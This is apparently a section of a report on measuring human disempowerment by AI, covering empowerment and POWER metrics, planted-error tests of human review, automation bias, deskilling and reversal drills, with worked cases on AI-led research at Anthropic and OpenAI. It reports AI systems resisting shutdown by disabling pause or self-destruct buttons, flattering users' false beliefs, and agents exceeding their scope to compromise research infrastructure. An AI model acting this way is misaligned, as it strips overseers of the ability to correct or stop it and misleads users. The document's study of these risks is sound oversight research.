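In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025). This is something like a threshold for one decision. In the model's terms, every decisive coalition for using nuclear weapons should be all human. That would not by itself prevent agenda control, since an AI system could still decide which warnings reach a president and which responses the president is offered.

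## Measuring how much people can still bring about

If only the president can order a nuclear strike, nobody else shares in the decision. But a president offered ten possible responses to a warning can bring about more outcomes than a president offered two. Counting votes or weapons doesn't capture this difference. Researchers in robotics and AI have developed measures of how many outcomes someone could bring about, or how many goals they could reach. Flexible influence is worth having because it lets people pursue many different goals.

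### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent, such as an animal or a robot, has over its surroundings. They treated the world as a communication channel, with actions going in and later states coming out. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the actions can carry into the later state:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

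A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the later state of the world, as far as the agent can perceive it. The probability that the agent takes action a is p(a). I(A; S) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. "Max over p(a)" means taking the highest value of I(A; S) across all ways of choosing between the actions, so E depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

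Suppose a person has four buttons, each with a different result, and presses them equally often. Before anyone knows which button the person pressed, there are four equally likely results, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the button removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits. If an AI system reroutes the buttons so that two of them give one result and two give another, empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even though the person can still press any of the four buttons.

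*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits and no control gives zero. Unreliable control falls in between. For example, two buttons that each give the right result 90% of the time, and the other button's result otherwise, give 0.53 bits instead of 1.

An assessor has to decide which parts of the world S covers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that picks out what the agent wants to control. For an energy ministry, S might include whether hospitals have electricity but not which cable supplies it. The assessor also has to decide whether people can change course along the way. In the 2005 definition, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) instead uses a later version,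 which suits people better because the agent can react to what it observes.

### POWER

Empowerment makes no reference to goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure called POWER as the average value an agent could achieve over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R represents one possible goal by assigning a reward to every state. γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

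For example, a town can sell a plot of land or keep it. If it keeps the land, it must build either a school or a park. All three outcomes are permanent. Suppose each outcome has an independent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1, so that only the permanent outcome matters. The best of n values is then n/(n + 1) on average.

| Position | Outcomes still possible | POWER | Empowerment, two steps ahead |
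|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 3 | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| After keeping the land | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| After selling it | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |

Once the town has sold the land, it has no choice left, so its empowerment is zero. Its POWER is still 1/2, because people without a choice get an average outcome, not the worst one. The measures also differ when there are many options. Going from 99 outcomes to 100 adds only 0.0001 to POWER, while every doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit of empowerment.

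Empowerment also depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. After one step, the town can only have sold or kept the land, so its empowerment before the decision is 1 bit instead of 1.58. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment keeps alternating between two values, one for odd numbers of steps and one for even. POWER avoids this by discounting later rewards.

POWER also has a weakness: it depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal were to sell the land, the town's POWER would be highest after the sale. Turner and colleagues address this by reassigning the values among the outcomes in every possible way. They prove that a position with more options, in a precise sense, has higher POWER than the alternative in at least as many of these reassignments as it has lower POWER. An assessor can therefore put more trust in a ranking of positions than in any single POWER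 figure.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" developed the POWER measure to study AI systems, not people. Its main result is that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. The paper adds that nobody yet formally understands when seeking POWER disempowers others. An assessor who finds that an AI system's POWER has risen therefore still has to measure how people's POWER has changed.

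### Buttons without labels

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a remote control for the universe would be of little use to someone who didn't know what its buttons did. If the remote has four unlabelled buttons, each with a different result, a person's empowerment is still 2 bits. But someone who wants a particular result and presses a button at random gets it only a quarter of the time.

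POWER has the same flaw, because it assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a lottery, where some ticket would win but it seems wrong to say that a player has the power to win. They suggest replacing the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. If there are five possible outcomes with values between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of them scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. People can therefore gain power by learning what their actions do, and an AI system can reduce their power by withholding that information.

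Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build human limits into their measure from the start. For each goal a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, given what they know, the mistakes they make and how others behave. Then

individual power = log₂ of the sum of C² over all goals

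Squaring C gives more weight to goals that people can reach reliably. Four labelled buttons give 4 × 1² = 4, or 2 bits, as before. Four unlabelled buttons give 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, or −2 bits. Someone who can rely on one outcome but can't change it scores zero, so a negative score means that the person can't rely on even one outcome.

Measures that count only information can't distinguish a working interface from one that never delivers what the person wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. The first delivers the person's chosen goal 90% of the time. The second swaps the two goals, so the person never gets the right one. In both cases, an observer who watched the results would learn 0.9 bits about which goal the person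 was pursuing. An assessor therefore needs to check whether people get what they want.

### Many people over long periods

Heitzig and Potham also combine the scores of many people:

total power = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × individual power)

ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total penalises inequality, and they choose ξ = 1. In both cases in the table, two people have 4 bits between them.

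| First person | Second person | Sum | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1 bit |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 | −0.09 bits |

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) sets ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. With two or more beneficiaries, large enough gains can outweigh it. In general, gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can never outweigh the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others would therefore take a ξ of about 20. An assessor who reports total power should also report ξ, since it determines how many people must gain to justify taking away someone's last choice.

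The total also falls as the population grows. If a third person with 2 bits joined the two in the first row, total power would fall from 1 bit to 0.42, although nobody had lost anything. To compare different years, an assessor could replace the sum over people with an average.

Heitzig and Potham treat time in a similar way, so that high power later doesn't easily make up for very low power now. They also discount the future, by a factor of 0.99 per step in their experiment. If a step were a year, disempowerment a century away would count 37% as much as disempowerment today. An assessor worried about permanent loss would need a factor much closer to 1.

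The 2025 experiment used a small simulated grid with one robot and one human, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, so it helped without guessing what the human wanted. But with only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the measure handles inequality. The 2026 paper analyses toy situations mathematically and has no experiments.

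The distribution of empowerment matters because an assistant that helps one person can disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that moves boxes in a grid to increase one person's empowerment while a bystander pursues their own goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in 27% to 96% of the grids. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and much depended on the assistant's objective. An assessor who surveyed only an AI system's users would miss these losses.

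### Monitors and targets

A measure can be good for monitoring human power while an AI system pursues other goals, and still be unsafe as the system's own goal. A system given that goal looks for any way to raise the score, including ways that do people no good.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one of them. An assistant can either help with the goals or activate a board of seven unrelated switches. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step. That gives 8 choices, or 3 bits, per step, and 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. With help, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore activate the board, and the person would never reach a goal.

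Measuring goals instead of information prevents this, but Heitzig and Potham found other problems with their own measure. A robot that maximised it would probably disable its self-destruct button, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. If it estimated that it was very useful, it might disable its pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about each other when those beliefs helped them to coordinate. To reduce such risks, Heitzig and Potham have the robot favour actions with higher scores without always taking the highest-scoring one, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. They think it might still be safer than training AI systems on ordinary rewards, but toy models are weak evidence for that.

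The disabled button is also a problem for monitoring. Suppose people can reliably reach 32 goals (5 bits) with an AI system's help and 4 goals (2 bits) without it. If the system makes itself impossible to switch off, the 5 bits may look more secure than before, even though people now depend on the system completely. An assessor should report both figures, for the same reason as with the pension fund whose AI agents might go rogue.

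Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on the measurement used to monitor it, because doing so corrupts the measurement. Developers who repeatedly pick whichever model scores best would cause a milder version of the same problem, even if they never trained on the score.

### Approximations

Nobody can compute any of these measures for a whole society. One person with 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, and the result of each depends on what millions of other people do. Nobody has a model of society that could predict those results.

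Empowerment is hard to calculate even for a single robot. The usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action until the information stops rising. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) described it as needing too much computation for robots to use while they operate. Researchers have since estimated empowerment with neural networks, and Yang and colleagues estimated it by sampling many simulated runs. Others measure something simpler instead, such as the variety of end states an agent can reach.

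Some of these shortcuts change what they measure. Yang and colleagues calculate "effective" empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actual behaviour gives about the future. Someone who always presses the same button has an effective empowerment of zero, even if all four buttons work. A low score may mean that people have lost their options, or only that they are happy with the one they use.

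Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose an estimate that an assessor could make from the records of a working AI system. It needs two figures: P, how often people get the outcome they were pursuing, and q, how often they would get it by chance. The information that the results carry about people's goals is then at least

P × log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Suppose there are four possible goals and each session fulfils exactly one of them, so q is 1/4. A success rate of 90% gives 1.37 bits, 60% gives 0.40 and 25% gives zero. But a success rate of 0% gives 0.42 bits, so a service that always delivered the wrong thing would score slightly higher than one that was right 60% of the time. The assessor should therefore report P and q alongside the result. The measure also requires a record of what people were trying to do, and that record won't show the goals they have already given up on.

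For a single organisation, an assessor can apply Heitzig and Potham's formula for individual power to a list of goals like the energy ministry's. If the ministry has a 95% chance of achieving each of its 75 feasible goals, the formula gives 6.08 bits. If only 60 remain within reach, at the same chance, it gives 5.76. Losing a fifth of the goals lowers the score by only 0.32 bits because the formula takes a logarithm, so the assessor should also report the number of goals within reach. The list has to stay the same from year to year, since splitting every goal into two equally reachable ones would add a full bit without increasing the ministry's control.

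## Testing human review and the ability to take control back

An energy ministry might count "stop a dangerous switching order" among the goals it can reach, because an official has to approve every order its AI agents propose. But it can reach that goal only if the official would notice a dangerous order and refuse it. Officials are rubber-stamping if they approve orders without any check that could have led them to refuse. The ministry also needs another way to run the grid if it stops trusting its agents. An assessor can test both abilities by giving reviewers decisions they should reject and by having people do the agents' work for a while.

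### Planting errors

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending human overseers examples they should flag and checking whether they do. In a planted-error test of this kind, the assessor mixes deliberately faulty decisions with real ones, counts how many of the faulty ones the overseer rejects, and makes sure nobody carries out the ones the overseer misses.

Suppose the assessor plants 50 faulty switching orders and the official rejects 20. The catch rate p is 20/50, or 40%. Since 50 is a small sample, the official's long-run rate could be higher or lower. The usual 95% confidence interval for n planted errors is

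p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

which gives 40% ± 14 points, or 26% to 54%. If the agents make 200 real errors a year that are about as hard to spot, somewhere between 93 and 147 of them would get past the official.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. An official who caught all 50 errors would get an interval of 100% ± 0, even though the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 6% here. To show that the official misses fewer than 1% of errors, the assessor would need about 300 planted errors and no misses. Where a single miss would be a disaster, showing that review is good enough therefore takes far more planted errors than exposing poor review does.

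An official who rejected every order would catch all the planted errors, so the assessor also has to count rejections of sound orders. An official who rejects 40% of the faulty orders and 2% of the sound ones can tell them apart to some extent, but one who rejects 40% of both is doing no better than rejecting orders at random.

The results of a review test depend heavily on which errors the testers plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers of scientific papers by planting 100 errors, ten per paper, drawn from a list of 62 kinds. The first errors were so basic that the AI models caught them all. To make harder ones, the testers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, they removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Human reviewers may also find it harder to notice what is missing,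 so a test for the ministry should include orders that leave out a safety step. It should also include faults in the agents' intermediate work because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its final output.

Planted errors also make the override rate easier to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers the review of software that AI models write and test, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Suppose experts find errors in 2% of a sample of the agents' orders, while the official overrides 0.1% of all orders. Even if every override is right, the official catches at most one error in 20.

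The same work lists other conditions for real review, each with something to measure. Reviewers should be able to do the task without the AI system's help, so the assessor measures their catch rate when they work alone. They should record their own judgement before they see the machine's. They also need more time than a competent person takes to check the decision. Where they can't have that much time, people should set limits on the system in advance instead of queuing decisions for someone to approve.

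### What planted errors miss

A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that the test concentrates on failures people already expect. The commenter adds that the test ignores reviewers who see a fault but don't act, perhaps because they fear liability, and organisations that respond too slowly after a reviewer acts.

The assessor can partly answer the second complaint by tracking what happens to each planted error. Suppose interviews show that the official noticed 30 of the 50 faulty orders but approved ten of them because a manager had complained about delays. The official rejected the other 20, and the control room acted on 14 of those rejections in time, so review stopped 28% of the errors. Of the 36 errors that got through, the official missed 20 and knowingly approved ten, and the control room did not act in time on the other six. Better training would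 help only with the 20 that the official missed.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice "fictional human oversight". It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently, and checking afterwards whether they could change outcomes.

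Errors that nobody thought to plant are harder to test for. The assessor can ask outsiders to design some of the errors, and can look back at approved decisions that later turned out badly. Some faults, though, can be found only by studying many decisions together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a commercial sepsis-prediction system that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not see these error rates because they met the alerts one patient at a time.

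Testing can also change the behaviour it measures. Reviewers who know that some decisions are fake may look harder, which is why *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting faults to keep reviewers alert. An assessor who tests for only one week will probably overstate how well people review during the rest of the year.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues studied it with what was in effect a planted-error test. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

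| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the AI system was simulated, that nothing depended on the ratings, and that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40. The lower error rate of real systems may not be reassuring, since people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

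A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI system missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Planted errors should therefore include dangerous cases that the system fails to flag.

Training people about AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they chose. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those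 doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor took it. It also had no group without AI advice, so part of the gap may exist because the first group had fewer correct recommendations to help them, not because the errors misled them.

The design of the review process also affects how well people catch errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for carbon emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. An organisation that requires a written justification for every refusal, but not for approvals, may therefore be making its review worse. Bonuses for good performance had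 no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics, and sceptics caught errors more reliably.

Such results may not fully carry over to people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks from their own work, while several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about. When experts did show the bias on familiar tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. The radiologists are an exception, though they too had nothing at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of the bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. An assessor should therefore test the organisation's own reviewers on their own cases rather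 than rely on a published figure.

Asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident even though they missed defects that produced no visible warning. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed the defects.

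People can still do better with AI than without it. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading work by 44%. Patients have good reason to want that. But a hospital can't tell from a better detection rate whether its radiologists would notice if an update made the system worse.

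Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that people benefit most when they can check the output easily. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. In a trial of 50 doctors working on complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently could not tell when to follow the model. An assessor who saw only that they often disagreed with it might have mistaken the disagreement for effective review.

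### Skills after AI arrives

A reviewer who once knew the work may lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that began using AI detection in some examinations in late 2021. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after in which doctors worked without it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

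All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop. But the study was observational and short. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not rule out other differences. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It found no significant loss of skill.

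| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The rise in the last row almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been (interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but is consistent with a small one.

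Both studies could be right, since they measured different things. AI helps mainly with small adenomas, and a doctor who had become worse at noticing the smallest ones might not score lower on the Norwegian measure. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a further colonoscopy study, likewise calls that study's result reassuring. The evidence justifies measuring unaided skill regularly, but not assuming that AI use destroys it.

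### People deciding with an AI assistant

People who use an AI assistant for private decisions are usually the only ones who review its answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic collaborators, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. Claude models did the rating. On a test set, over 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

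Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common serious problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' theories that others were secretly persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. In 0.018% of all conversations, the researchers saw signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This figure is probably too low, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell Claude.

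Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Satisfaction scores would therefore mislead an assessor, and so would a system trained only on immediate approval. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the assistants or the people giving feedback changed.

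Researchers can also test the assistants themselves. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six sets of 500 simulated requests, written with the help of AI models. Another AI model scored the answers.

| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information the user left out | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42% |
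| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 33% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values. Progress was also uneven, with Claude 3.5 models scoring around 90% on social boundaries and the later Claude 4 models scoring between 12% and 24%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's products.

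The judgements behind the tested behaviours are contestable. For example, an experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as a target or an objective measure of agency. The tests also cover only single replies to simulated users, so they can show whether an assistant leaves room for human judgement, but not whether real people exercise that judgement.

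### A reversal test

Being able to reject a system's individual decisions is of limited use to people who cannot manage without the system. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark reversibility by assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if they began losing it faster. To be able to restore it, they would need to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and the bodies through which people deliberate.

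Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why a loss of control might become irreversible, and they suggest what to examine. The assessor has to find out whether any step in taking back control needs the AI systems' cooperation, including for access to passwords, payments or messages. The assessor also has to test whether people still have the skills to take over, and work out before an emergency how long it would take to remove the systems and what it would cost.

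Here is how a reversal test might look for an invented office whose AI agents decide 1,200 housing benefit claims a day.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| What power would people take back? | Deciding every claim |
| Who would do it? | The director, who can suspend the agents without the supplier's help |
| Who has the skills? | 20 caseworkers who still decide some claims unaided |
| How many staff would it take? | 100, at 12 claims a day each |
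| How soon could they start? | 20 at once, 50 after 20 working days, 100 after 120 |
| Are the records usable? | Yes, staff can read the rules and past decisions without the agents |
| Has the office run a drill? | No |

The director can switch the agents off today, but the office could not replace them for six months. In the first 20 working days, its staff would decide 240 claims a day and the backlog would grow by 960 a day. Over the next 100 working days it would grow by 600 a day, reaching 79,200 claims (19,200 + 60,000). A director who knows this will hesitate to switch the agents off, even if they are making serious mistakes.

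By the same calculation, the backlog would stop growing at 43,200 if the office could train the last 50 caseworkers by day 60. If a fifth of claims are urgent, the 20 practised caseworkers could protect the people in most need by deciding all of those claims from the first day.

Without a drill, these figures are guesses. If out-of-practice caseworkers can decide only eight claims a day, the office needs 150 people instead of 100. A good drill gives staff little warning, cuts off other AI tools they might use, and measures both the speed and accuracy of their decisions. It should also include the director's decision to stop the agents. The assessor should repeat the drill, because a recovery time that grows from six months to two years is an early sign that the power is becoming irreversible. Even a successful drill covers only one office, and, as with the pension funds, taking control back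 would be harder if many offices tried it at once.

People assigned to take over from an automated system may be unable to do so safely, as happened on Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had full authority and working controls, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew let the aircraft stall. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French accident investigators reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings there.

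Falling back to manual control can also work. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent staff to the substations to operate the equipment by hand, and restored supply within hours.

### When losing a skill is harmless

People have always given up skills when better tools arrived, and mostly they have been right to. Sharma and colleagues do not consider people disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, because they do not need the old skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgement. On this view, a reversal test that required every old skill would waste effort and deprive people of useful tools.

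The objection is right about most skills, but whether losing a skill is harmless also depends on the setting. A driver whose satellite navigation fails notices quickly, can ask for directions, and loses perhaps an hour. On a warship, an enemy may jam or falsify the signal when the crew most needs it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, partly because of such threats.

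A lost skill is usually harmless if people can still tell when the tool has failed and can get the same result another way before the failure does serious damage. They could use the old skill or a second tool, as long as the second tool doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Only some people need to keep the skill. The benefits office, for example, needs enough practised caseworkers to handle urgent claims and train others.

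Unlike most skills, the ability to judge whether an AI system is doing what people want is also what people need to notice that anything has gone wrong. Someone who can no longer do long division can still see that a $4,000 bill for two coffees is wrong, but a caseworker who no longer knows what a fair decision looks like can't tell when a decision is unfair. If all the caseworkers in an office have lost that knowledge, the office can't tell either.

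## Reaching a verdict: worked cases

To reach a verdict, an assessor has to apply all three tests to the same case and weigh the measures together. These measures include who owns the organisation, who votes in it, how many planted errors its reviewers catch, and how long its staff would need to take over from its AI agents. AI research at the leading laboratories is a good first case because whoever directs it shapes later AI systems, and because Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures about it in 2026.

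### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

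According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own contribution, the index has the same bias.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses different measures. It says that people "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

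The newest evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that AI's fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

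Both companies pass most of the appointment test within their own operations. They have the right to decide who writes their code, they chose to delegate, and they can withdraw the delegation. People at OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July, after the company discovered that agents had exceeded their scope and compromised its research infrastructure. They shut down the service that the company's training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

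However, this was not a collective choice. The results of this research will affect people who have no say in either company, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the US administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. An assessor should therefore list this as power that AI agents hold by individual appointment, without a collective decision.

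Closer human control was feasible, because the laboratories had it a few months earlier. Giving up the agents would have slowed their progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the original, and progress that takes a year at the doubled pace would take 20 months. A company that slowed down alone might lose its lead, but companies that slowed down together would not lose ground to each other.

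Anthropic has accepted some delay on its own. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. This objection is fair, and it limits what an assessor can infer about how much slack the company has.

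The share test gives a mixed result. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude did not lead fell very fast, from over 99% to 74% in six months. But the test concerns what people can take back, and OpenAI's July shutdown is good evidence that people could still stop the work. It is weaker evidence that they could reduce the total amount of work. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training runs fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved other models onto the free chips and made up about 85% of the drop, leaving the overall amount of work almost unchanged.

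Stopping the agents is also easier than replacing them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that beginners fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. At OpenAI, attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Neither fact shows that people have lost skills, and Anthropic's hiring changed for other reasons too, but an assessor would expect to see both early on if skills were being lost.

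### What the laboratory figures cannot show

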